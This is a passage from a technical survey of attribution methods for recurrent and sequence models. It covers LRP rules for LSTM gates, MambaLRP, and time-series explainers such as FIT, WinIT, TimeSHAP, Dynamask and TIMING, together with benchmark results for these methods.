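A gate passes its share on to the current input and the previous output, which determined the gate's value. The signal-take-all rule instead assigns 1.0 to the past and 0.8 to the present input. The proportional rule divides by the sum of two numbers that the network multiplies, so it fails when they sum to zero, as when the gate is 0.8 and the candidate is −0.8. A version that uses absolute values avoids this.

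In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for signal-take-all. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is zero. Moving from the nearest such point to the actual values changes only the signal, so a first-order approximation gives the signal all the credit. The argument is exact if the signal is linear or passes through a ReLU, but approximate for the usual tanh.

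Over several steps, signal-take-all multiplies the forget gates together, so an input's relevance shrinks as the network forgets it. The rule assigns an input no relevance for erasing earlier information. In the example above, the second input supplied 1 to the final state but also halved what remained of the first. Occlusion gave the second input 0, while signal-take-all gives it 1, the amount it supplied.

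### The same rule as a modified gradient

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that signal-take-all equals gradient×input with the gate held constant. Let the gate be $g$, the signal $s$, and their product $z = gs$. With $g$ constant, $z$ changes by $g$ for each unit of $s$, so

$$R_s = s\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial s} = s\cdot g\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial z} = z\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial z} = R_z, \qquad R_g = 0$$

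In the cell above, this gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ for the old memory and $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ for the candidate. Ordinary gradient×input also assigns the same amounts to the gates, so the total is 3.6, twice the value of the new memory.

The other rules have similar equivalents. To share a product equally, the program holds half of its value constant. For an activation such as tanh, LRP passes all the relevance to the input, and the equivalent is to treat the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ as constant. This corrects the second example at the start of this section, raising the score of the decisive 5 from 0.0009 with gradient×input to 0.9999.

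These modifications leave the prediction unchanged, and automatic differentiation can then compute the attributions. The linear rule no longer needs $\epsilon$, because the calculation contains no division. Arras and colleagues found that, on transformers, this approach was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that applied LRP rules layer by layer.

### Scoring a phrase by itself

Adding up word scores may not show how a network combines words such as "not" and "good". Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs in 2018, scores a whole phrase directly. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, explain that it repeats the network's forward pass while keeping two contributions separate, one from the chosen word or phrase and one from the rest of the sentence. The final state becomes

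$$h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T$$

where $\beta_T$ is the phrase's part and $\gamma_T$ the rest. If the output layer has weights $w_c$ for class $c$, the phrase's score is $w_c^{\top}\beta_T$.

Sigmoid and tanh don't split a sum into separate parts, so the method has to replace them with linear approximations. Each gate then also splits into a part due to the phrase and a part due to the rest of the sentence. Suppose the phrase accounts for all of a memory of 2, and a forget gate of 0.5 splits into 0.3 due to the phrase and 0.2 due to the rest. The gate keeps 1.0 of the memory. Of this, 0.6 comes from the phrase alone, and 0.4 comes from multiplying the phrase's memory by the rest of the sentence's part of the gate. Any such method needs a rule for whether the 0.4 counts toward the phrase or the rest of the sentence.

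To study a negation, a user can score "good", "not" and "not good" separately. If "good" is positive by itself and "not good" is negative, the network has combined the two words. With LRP, the user has to infer this from the scores of the individual words. In the comparison by Arras, Osman and colleagues, signal-take-all LRP gave negations an average score of 2.5 for the class "negative" and gave the positive words after them an average of −1.4. In "very good" and similar pairs, the intensifier scored 1.1 and the positive word 4.5 for the class "very positive".

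The earlier work on sentiment had found that the score of "not" depends on the context. For the class "very negative", "not" had a positive score before a word like "good" and a negative score before one like "horrible". LRP also helped to explain why the network misclassified the sentence "it never fails to engage us". The scores suggested that the network had responded to "fails" but not to "never", although it handled "never engages us" correctly.

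### Tests on arithmetic and film reviews

To test the methods against known answers, Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each input had two slots. The two numbers to be added or subtracted were in the first slot, and the rest, which didn't affect the answer, were in the second. Each LSTM had a single memory cell, and the test sequences had 13 or 14 steps. Ideally, the correlation between a number's score and its value is 1, except for the second number in subtraction, where it is −1.

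Gradient×input, occlusion, signal-take-all LRP and contextual decomposition were all nearly perfect on addition. Their results differed on subtraction, because the network had to keep track of which number came first. The table gives averages over 50 trained networks. Its last column comes from a separate test on film reviews, which deleted up to three of the highest-scoring words. Zero is the effect of deleting random words, and 100 is the effect of deleting the words whose removal most reduced the predicted probability.

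| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of scores on the two numbers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% | 92 |
| LRP, everything to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% | 97 |
| LRP, in proportion | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% | 15 |
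| LRP, equal shares | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% | −3 |

Signal-take-all was the only method that did well on both tasks. The proportional rule put 15% of the scores on the two relevant numbers, about what an even spread over 13 or 14 steps would give. Occlusion probably failed at subtraction because the networks had always received two relevant numbers and gave unpredictable outputs when one was missing. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because saturated gates make its linear approximations inaccurate.

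Occlusion's high score on film reviews is less impressive because the test deletes words, much as occlusion itself does. The test is also weak evidence for contextual decomposition, because it can't detect a method's failure at subtraction. For words that counted against the correct class, signal-take-all scored only 49 on the same scale and contextual decomposition 36. The squared gradient scored −18, worse than random, because it has no sign and its lowest values mark words that hardly matter.

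LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for a whole sentence, whereas contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for each word. Signal-take-all has some independent support, since Poerner and colleagues found LRP with this rule among the best methods on a grammatical task. Arras and colleagues, who proposed the rule, regard the arithmetic test as one that a good method must pass, but not as proof that it will work on harder problems. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, they report that the rule did worse on this arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the gates had begun to store the numbers.

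### When the gate carries the information

They also constructed a task in which a gate has to carry information. A player collects coins, but coins count only after the player has picked up a money bag, and the LSTM predicts the total reward. It learned to store whether the player had the bag and use this to open the input gate of a coin counter.

In a simplified case, the input gate is 0 until the player has the bag and 1 afterwards, and each coin supplies a candidate of 1. Two coins collected after the bag bring the memory to 2. Signal-take-all gives each coin 1 and the bag nothing, although the memory would be 0 without the bag. The equal rule gives each coin 0.5 and the gates a total of 1, which can be passed back to the bag. In the actual experiment, signal-take-all did not identify the bag as relevant, while the equal and proportional rules both did, though they lost a little relevance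 along the way.

The LSTM in that experiment was simpler than usual, with no forget or output gates and an input gate that received only the previous outputs of the memory cells. Such changes make the relevance easier to follow but may require more memory cells. No rule suits every case for a standard LSTM, whose gates may regulate information or carry it.

### From LSTMs to Mamba

State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, face the same problem. The best known is Mamba, whose main component computes

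$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

If $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ were fixed, the component would be linear. In Mamba they depend on the current input, so $\bar{A}_t$ works much like a forget gate and $\bar{B}_t$ like an input gate. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, calculated where gradient×input fails to conserve relevance in this design, and corrected three places:

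- The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76 but gradient×input gives 2.18. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant restores 1.76.
- In the state-space component, they hold $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ constant at each step, which amounts to signal-take-all.
- Mamba then multiplies the result by a gate that also depends on the input, which doubles the relevance. They hold half of the product constant, which gives the two factors equal shares.

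Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose equal shares for the last product, although that rule had failed on LSTMs. Unlike an LSTM gate, which lies between 0 and 1, this gate is the output of a SiLU, which can be negative or greater than 1, so it may carry content of its own. They also tried holding just one factor constant and found that it worked less well. They suggest that equal shares preserve more of the gradient's direction.

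They checked conservation by comparing the sum of the scores with the output in a 130-million-parameter language model and an image model. The sum was often far from the output for gradient×input but close for MambaLRP, with the remaining difference due to biases. Conservation alone is weak evidence, because dividing the output equally among all the words would also satisfy it. More importantly, they report that MambaLRP's explanations were far better than those of the other methods they tested, including integrated gradients, LRP without these changes, and two methods that treat Mamba's calculation as a form of attention.

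### Does the best rule depend on the model?

In a 2025 study, Arras and colleagues compared the two product rules directly, although they used transformers, which are not recurrent. A transformer multiplies the content of each word by an attention weight, much as an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate. LRP assigns no relevance to the attention weight, while a variant, AttnLRP, assigns it an equal share and passes that share further back. The models had to choose the singular or plural form of a verb, and the expected explanation was the verb's subject. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always has the highest score and ½ if it always comes second.

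| Model | Attention weight gets nothing | Equal shares | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.407 | 0.326 |

The equal-shares rule did better on BERT and Llama, while signal-take-all did better on GPT-2. The same rule did better on a larger model from each family, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Arras and colleagues could not explain it. They propose extending the test to state-space models and to xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM. The best rule for an older LSTM may not be the best for these designs, so both rules are worth trying on a task with a known answer when explaining their predictions.

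## How can parts of a sequence be removed without breaking time order?

Relevance propagation needs rules that fit the architecture. A more general approach is to remove part of the sequence, run the model again and see what changes. Occlusion does this, but its failure at subtraction suggests that running a network on inputs unlike its training data is risky.

Suppose a model reads a hospital patient's heart rate every hour and updates its estimate of the risk of death. The readings are 80, 82, 120 and 118. A good explanation has to meet three demands:

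- It should explain the risk at hour 3 using only the readings up to hour 3.
- It should replace a removed reading with one that the earlier readings make plausible. Replacing 120 with 0 describes a patient whose heart has stopped.
- It should credit a reading whose effect appears later. If the jump at hour 3 raises the estimated risk only at hour 5, the jump should still get the credit.

### Scoring the newest observations

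Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, start from the change in a prediction when a new time step arrives. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), credits a set of features $S$ with as much of that change as they can account for without the other new observations:

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

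$X_{0:t}$ contains all the observations up to time $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the total shift in the prediction, and the second is the shift left unexplained when only the features in $S$ are known at time $t$.

For example, if the predicted risk rises from 0.1 to 0.8 when a new heart rate and temperature arrive, the first term is 1.36. With only the heart rate known, the risk would be 0.7, which leaves 0.03 unexplained and gives the heart rate a score of 1.34. If the temperature alone would leave the risk at 0.1, it scores 0. If it would lower the risk to 0.05, it scores −0.54, because knowing only the temperature gives a worse estimate than knowing neither measurement.

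FIT treats a feature as unknown by drawing a value for it from a generator, a separate recurrent network trained to predict the next observations from the earlier ones. The draw also depends on the new values that FIT keeps. FIT then averages the model's predictions over several draws.

These replacements are plausible, but they can lead FIT to credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose heart rate and blood pressure always rise together and the model uses only blood pressure. When FIT keeps only the heart rate, the generator fills in the matching blood pressure, so the model makes the same prediction and FIT gives heart rate full credit.

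FIT's clearest success was on simulated series that switch between two hidden states, with a different feature determining the label in each. Its area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.171, while no other method exceeded 0.041. But the benchmark treated a feature as important only at the moment the state changed, even though the feature still determined the label at later steps. This favors methods that score changes, as FIT does. Gradient methods often marked the feature throughout the state, which counted as an error but may have described the network correctly.

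### Effects that appear later

Tonekaboni and colleagues left delayed effects out of the scope of their method, FIT, and its formula can't handle them. Suppose a spike at step 2 raises the predicted risk at step 4, whatever the readings at step 4 are. The prediction doesn't change at step 2, so the spike scores about zero. At step 4 the prediction shifts a lot, and none of the shift is left unexplained whichever feature FIT keeps. FIT therefore gives every feature at step 4 full credit, although none of those readings caused the change.

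In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) tested FIT on series in which a spike in one of three features changes the label. FIT's AUPRC was 0.803 when the label changed immediately and 0.002 when it changed two steps later. Their method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), scored 1.000 and 0.996.

WinIT gives each observation a separate score for each prediction within a window of $N$ steps. It can't simply delete one reading, because the next reading of the same feature often carries much the same information. Instead it removes a whole stretch and compares two stretches that differ by one step:

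$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Here $i(S)_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at time $b$ when the values of $S$ from $a$ to $b$ are unknown. When $a = b$, the score is just $i(S)_a^a$. A generator fills in the unknown values using only observations from before time $a$.

In the example, the spike at step 2 raises the predicted probability at step 4 from 0.1 to 0.9. Nothing in the generator's input indicates that a spike is coming, so it fills the gap with ordinary values.

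| Steps removed | Probability at step 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | – |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Step 2 scores 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and steps 3 and 4 score 0. WinIT averages over the window to give each observation a single score. With $N = 3$, step 2 gets (0 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.27, from its effects on the predictions at steps 2, 3 and 4. With $N = 2$, it gets 0. In Leung and colleagues' test, accuracy likewise rose until the window reached three steps and then levelled off. The running time grows in proportion to the window length, which the user has to choose.

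Because WinIT subtracts the effect of removing one stretch from that of removing a longer one, it can credit the step where a value first appeared instead of the step the model used. Suppose a reading jumps to 1 at step 2 and stays there, and the model uses only the latest reading, at step 3. If WinIT removes step 3 alone, the generator fills in another 1 based on step 2, so the prediction stays the same. Removing steps 2 and 3 together changes the prediction. WinIT therefore credits step 2 and gives step 3 nothing. This may suit a doctor who wants to know when the trouble began, but it would mislead a developer checking which inputs the model uses.

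*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) says that, of the existing methods, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask (a mask-based method described below) come closest to meeting its standard. One condition of that standard is that an input gets no credit if the prediction doesn't depend on it once the other inputs are known. FIT breaks this condition in the heart-rate example and WinIT breaks it in the step-2 example, so the paper's assessment seems too generous.

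### Shapley values for events

A recurrent network that checks bank transactions for fraud bases its prediction on the latest transaction and on a hidden state that summarises the earlier ones. An explanation that freezes the hidden state and varies only the latest transaction ignores the customer's history. Treating the hidden state as one more feature gives that whole history a single score. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) varies the entire sequence instead and computes approximate Shapley values for its parts. In the fraud detection model it studied, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the model's score on average when the model predicted fraud, so freezing the hidden state would have missed more than half of the score.

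TimeSHAP scores events, features and cells, where a cell is one feature of one event. To remove an event, it replaces all of that event's features with their averages in the training data. To remove a feature, it replaces that feature with its average at every event.

The number of coalitions doubles with every event, so TimeSHAP first merges the old events that hardly matter. It splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part and computes the exact Shapley value of the old part, which takes four runs of the model:

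$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{old}) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{old and recent}) - f(\text{recent})\big]$$

The pruning method starts with only the latest event in the recent part and moves the split back one event at a time until the old part's weight, $w_{\text{old}}$, falls below a threshold. The old part then counts as a single player. If it holds 53 of 60 events, eight players remain, and the number of coalitions falls from over $10^{18}$ to 256. Bento and colleagues report that sequences flagged as fraud could shrink to a tenth of their length.

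This shortcut can hide old events whose effects cancel. If a login from a new device raised the score by 0.3 and a later identity check lowered it by 0.3, their combined value would be near zero. TimeSHAP could merge them and report them as unimportant, although either one alone would have changed the score considerably.

Scoring cells, each of which is one feature at one event, requires more merging. In an illustration with 60 events and 10 features, pruning merges the first 53 events into one group, and two of the remaining events and three features pass a relevance threshold. TimeSHAP scores the six cells at their intersections separately. It merges the other cells of each relevant event into one group, does the same for each relevant feature, and puts the remaining cells into one further group. Including the pruned group, this makes 13 players instead of 600.

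TimeSHAP explains a prediction from all the events that led up to it, so it can credit an event whose effect is delayed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction at every step. This version, IT-SHAP, explains each prediction from the steps up to that time. TimeSHAP's main weakness is that it replaces removed events with an average transaction, which may not resemble any real one and doesn't depend on what the customer had just done.

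### Learned masks and local averages

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced, is the counterpart for sequences of an edge mask, with a learned weight $m$ for each feature at each time. A low weight moves a value towards an average of its neighbours in time:

$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

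The replacement has three versions. One averages over a window on both sides of the current step, one averages over a window that ends at the current step, and one blurs the series more strongly as the weight falls. If a model makes a prediction at every step, only the second preserves time order, because the other two mix later readings into earlier ones. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses a moving average of earlier values in its hospital application.

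The averages in these formulas include the value they replace, so part of a spike remains after masking. In the series 80, 82, 120, 84, 80, a weight of 0 turns the 120 into 95 with one neighbour on each side, and into 101 with only the previous reading. With these replacements, Dynamask can detect changes but not constant levels. If a patient's lactate is high throughout the stay, its local average equals its actual value, so masking it has no effect and nothing in the optimisation gives it a high weight, however much the model relies on it.

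The loss has one term for the change in the prediction and another for the size of the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(M) = \|\mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_a\|^2$$

The function $\mathrm{vecsort}$ sorts the weights in ascending order, and $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, where a fraction $a$ of the entries are ones. For four weights and $a = 0.5$, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The weights 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.10, while four weights of 0.5 give a loss of 1. The loss therefore pushes the mask to clearly select half the values, whichever half preserves the prediction best. The user picks $a$ and can raise it gradually to see which values enter first. Dynamask also penalises abrupt changes in the weights between consecutive time steps.

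Later methods changed what fills the gaps or what the mask covers. According to Jang, Kim and Yang's *TIMING* (2025), Extrmask learns the replacement values along with the mask, and ContraLSP uses contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples, to deal with unrealistic inputs. They also found that such masks tend to give no importance to evidence against the prediction, as GNNExplainer's masks do on graphs. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) masks combinations of time and frequency instead of points in time. This suits rhythms, such as a machine's vibration, that don't occur at a single time step. The paper, which itself proposes a masking method, describes masking as the dominant approach to explaining time series.

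### Integrated gradients, one stretch at a time

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scale down every reading in the series by the same factor. Halfway between the baseline and the input, the readings 80, 82 and 120 become 40, 41 and 60. Jang and colleagues object that such values may never have appeared in the training data. They also object that the ratios between the steps never change, so the method can't show what happens when the pattern over time is disrupted.

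Their method, TIMING, shrinks only some of the values and keeps the rest as they are. For a mask $M$ with 1 for every value to shrink, the score of feature $d$ at time $t$ is

$$x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1 - M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the predicted probability of the chosen class. The final score is the average over random masks in which that value is among those to shrink. The masks consist of continuous segments, so that the values TIMING keeps also form continuous stretches. To save time, it draws one new mask at each point of the path instead of computing a full path for every mask.

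The earlier example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, shows what the masks add.

| Values that shrink | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| both (ordinary integrated gradients) | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | – |
| $x_2$ only | – | 1 |
| average | 1 | 0.5 |

The masks show that $x_2$ also matters, since the output would be 0 without it. But the scores now add up to 1.5 while the output is 1, so TIMING does not satisfy completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

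The TIMING paper measures the benefit by removing the top-scoring points one at a time and adding up the changes in the prediction, because evidence for and against the prediction can cancel when many points are removed at once. For a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342, random masks of single points at most 0.354, and segments 0.366. Each figure had a standard error of about 0.02, so this is weak evidence for segments. The gain over integrated gradients was much larger on boiler sensor data, where TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients 0.752.

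TIMING still moves the chosen segments towards zero. This is a mild change if the data are rescaled to have an average of zero, but a segment of zeros between real readings can still create jumps that no patient would produce.

### Generating a realistic series

Another line of work treats an explanation as an information bottleneck. It looks for a part $X'$ of the series $X$ that retains as little of the series as possible but still determines the prediction $Y$:

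$$\min_{X'}\ I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the prediction gets. The mutual information terms are impractical to compute for long series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them in TimeX++, a successor to the explainer TimeX. One network gives each value a probability $\pi$ of belonging to the explanation. A second network, the generator, turns the selected values into a complete series that should resemble the training data and receive the original prediction. Further penalties discourage fragmented masks and limit how far the generated series moves from a reference series. The reference keeps the selected values in place and fills the other positions with random values from the data.

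For each value, the penalty that stands in for $I(X; X')$ is

$$\pi \log\frac{\pi}{r} + (1 - \pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}$$

It is zero at $\pi = r$. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a push towards sparse explanations, but their default for attribution is $r = 0.5$, which draws irrelevant values towards one half rather than zero. The ranking can still be right if the important values rise above one half. A more serious problem is that the generator receives the entire series along with the mask. It could copy useful information from outside the selection, which might preserve the prediction for reasons the mask doesn't show. Only the penalty on distance from the reference discourages this copying.

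On a set of heartbeat recordings, TimeX++ had an AUPRC of 0.660, compared with 0.472 for TimeX and 0.418 for integrated gradients. All these tests used a transformer, so the results may not carry over to recurrent networks. When Jang and colleagues applied an earlier version of TimeX++ to their recurrent network for intensive care, it scored 0.027 on their measure, far below the 0.342 for integrated gradients.

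TimeX++ can also search for counterfactuals by allowing changes only inside a small mask. On the heartbeat recordings, it obtained the desired prediction 85% of the time and changed about 8% of the values. CoMTE, which replaces stretches with parts of other series, succeeded every time but changed the whole recording.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps Shapley-style scores but changes what is scored and how removed parts are replaced. It scores features of regions that a specialist would name, such as the sharp spike in a heartbeat, and can also score facts such as the patient's age. When a feature is removed, a statistical model generates a new version of its region that fits the remaining features and joins up with the signal on either side. On synthetic data, GRAIL's explanations scored 0.872 for faithfulness when the test regenerated regions this way and −0.184 when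 it used a filler that ignored realism, so the measured faithfulness of an explanation can depend heavily on the replacement method.

### Must networks that agree on real data get the same explanation?

Suppose one network outputs $x_2$ and another outputs $x_2 + 0.5(x_2 - x_1)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every real series, the two networks give the same output on all real data. But if a method replaces $x_1 = 1$ with 0 and leaves $x_2 = 1$, the first network still outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5, so the method attributes importance to $x_1$ only in the second network.

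*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* counts this as an error because it requires an explanation to depend only on how a network behaves on data that can occur. TimeSHAP, integrated gradients and every other method in its two experiments failed a test of this requirement. Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The second network does use $x_1$, and a broken sensor would reveal how it differs from the first. A developer would want to know about that, while a doctor reading an explanation for an ordinary patient might reasonably not care.

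In another test, the first reading influenced the second, but the network used only the second. TimeSHAP and the gradient methods correctly gave the first reading a score of zero, but ShapTime, another method that adapts Shapley values to time series, gave it 1.27.

### What the methods need from the network

None of these methods uses a recurrent network's gates or memory the way LRP does. Only some of them need gradients.

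| Method | Needs from the network | Replacement for a removed value |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | outputs | draw that fits the past and the new values FIT keeps |
| WinIT | outputs | draw that fits the past |
| TimeSHAP | outputs | average over the training data |
| Dynamask | outputs and gradients | average of neighbouring values |
| TIMING | gradients | gradual move to zero |
| TimeX++ | outputs and gradients | value from a trained generator |
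| GRAIL | outputs | newly drawn region |

A method that needs only a model's outputs can explain a model that a company offers as an online service, which was one reason Bento and colleagues chose this approach. TimeSHAP comes closest to using the recurrent structure, because its pruning works best when a network forgets old events. All the methods can also explain transformers and other sequence models if they have the necessary access to the model.

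### Graphs made of timed events

Some graphs change over time, such as a record of payments between accounts. Their natural unit is an event, which is an edge with a time attached. An explanation of a prediction at time 5 can include only events from before time 5, and the order of those events matters. If A pays B at time 1 and B pays C at time 3, information about A can reach C. If the payments happen in the opposite order, it can't, even though the graph looks the same without the times. An explainer can therefore discard many events before testing any.

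T-GNNExplainer and TempME explain networks on such graphs. T-GNNExplainer looks for a small set of earlier events that preserves the prediction, using a Monte Carlo tree search like SubgraphX's, guided by a trained network. TempME works with temporal motifs, which are small groups of connected events in a particular order, and selects those that matter most. Deleting an event requires no replacement value, but redundancy is still a problem. If A pays B every month, deleting one payment may not change the prediction, because the other payments carry the same information. Deleting all of them can leave a history unlike any in the training data.

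## How well do attribution methods for sequences do when tested?

As with graphs, researchers can't look up which parts of a sequence a trained network relied on. The earlier arithmetic tests avoided this problem by using tasks in which only two inputs could matter. For text and hospital records, researchers have had to build the expected answer into the data, or delete parts of the input and see how the output changes. The results depend heavily on the type of network, and several of the best-known results come from networks that aren't recurrent.

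### Finding the right sentence in a mixed document

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tests explanations on mixtures made by shuffling sentences from different documents and joining them ten at a time. If a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic labels a mixture "electronics", the explanation scores a hit when its highest-scoring word comes from a post about electronics. The test doesn't require anyone to mark the relevant words by hand, which is an advantage because people and networks may rely on different clues. For example, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname Kolstad in the newsgroup data are in electronics posts, so a network probably learns the name as a clue to the topic, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

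The networks included an LSTM, a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a non-recurrent convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns. In a second test, an LSTM read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. Here an explanation counts as a hit if it ranks the verb's subject highest. The table gives the share of hits.

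| Method | CNN, topics | GRU, topics | LSTM, topics | LSTM, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient×input | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| LRP, everything to the signal | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
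| LIMSSE | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

DeepLIFT works like LRP but explains the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on a baseline input. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the network on 3,000 short stretches of the text and fits a linear model to the outputs.

On the CNN, gradient×input did as well as LRP. On the LSTM it was 20 points worse, so a ranking of methods from a non-recurrent network may not hold for an LSTM. Integrated gradients hardly helped, although Poerner and colleagues had expected them to correct for saturation. They suggest that the path may need more than the 50 steps they used, which was fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues had needed for an LSTM. LIMSSE was best at topics, but on verbs it barely beat the 0.66 scored by a rule that always picks the last word before the verb.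 Its stretches contain at most six words, so it misses the link between a verb and a distant subject.

The test assumes that the decisive word comes from a sentence with the right label, but a positive review can contain a negative sentence. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust only the comparisons between methods, not the absolute figures. The test keeps each sentence intact, so it avoids the broken grammar that deleting words produces, but the networks were never trained on texts that mix sentences in this way.

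### The right moment but the wrong feature

A hospital record has many features, or measurements, at each time step, so an explanation has to identify both the step and the feature that mattered. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, using synthetic series with 50 features and 50 steps. They filled each series with noise from one of seven processes, such as a wave or an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before. In most versions, they then raised certain cells (each cell is one feature at one step) by 1 in one class and lowered them by 1 in the other. These cells could form a block in the middle, a block that moved from series to series, or a narrow band covering a few steps or a few features. In other versions, the position of the cells determined the class. The combinations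 gave 70 datasets, to which they added images of handwritten digits, with one axis treated as time.

They compared ten attribution methods against random scores on four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies layers of filters along the series. To evaluate a method, they selected its highest-scoring cells until these held a given share of the total score. They then computed precision and recall, weighting each cell by its score. Suppose the selected cells have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and only the first is informative. Precision is 6/10 = 0.6. If one informative cell with a score of 2 was left out, recall is 6/8 = 0.75.

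They also replaced the selected cells with values from the original noise process and measured the drop in accuracy. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could make the replacements resemble real noise, which is rarely possible with hospital data.

The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, replacing any method's top-ranked input cells lowered accuracy no more clearly than replacing random ones. The methods generally found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature in those steps. If a network relied on a patient's temperature at hour 3, for example, the attribution map would also highlight heart rate and blood pressure at hour 3. The methods with the steepest drops in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep drop wasn't a reliable sign of a good map.

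Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods don't properly separate time from features. A TCN's attribution maps were clear when its input was a digit arranged as one series of 784 pixels, but not when the same digit was arranged as 28 features over 28 steps. The maps were also clear for a CNN that treated an entire series as an image. They don't recommend converting series to images, because the network may become less accurate, and they leave open why the problem arises.

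The poor result for the LSTM is direct evidence about recurrent networks and fits the earlier finding that gradients fade as they pass back through an LSTM. But the comparison left out LRP, which did well on LSTMs in the tests by Poerner and colleagues and in the arithmetic tests, so it doesn't show that LSTMs can't be explained.

### Scoring the step first and the feature second

Since the methods usually found the right step, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score steps and features separately. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works with any attribution method:

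1. Set all features at one step to zero, compute the attribution map again, and add up the absolute changes in it. The total is the step's score. Repeat this for every step.
2. At each step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes again. Multiply this total by the step's score.

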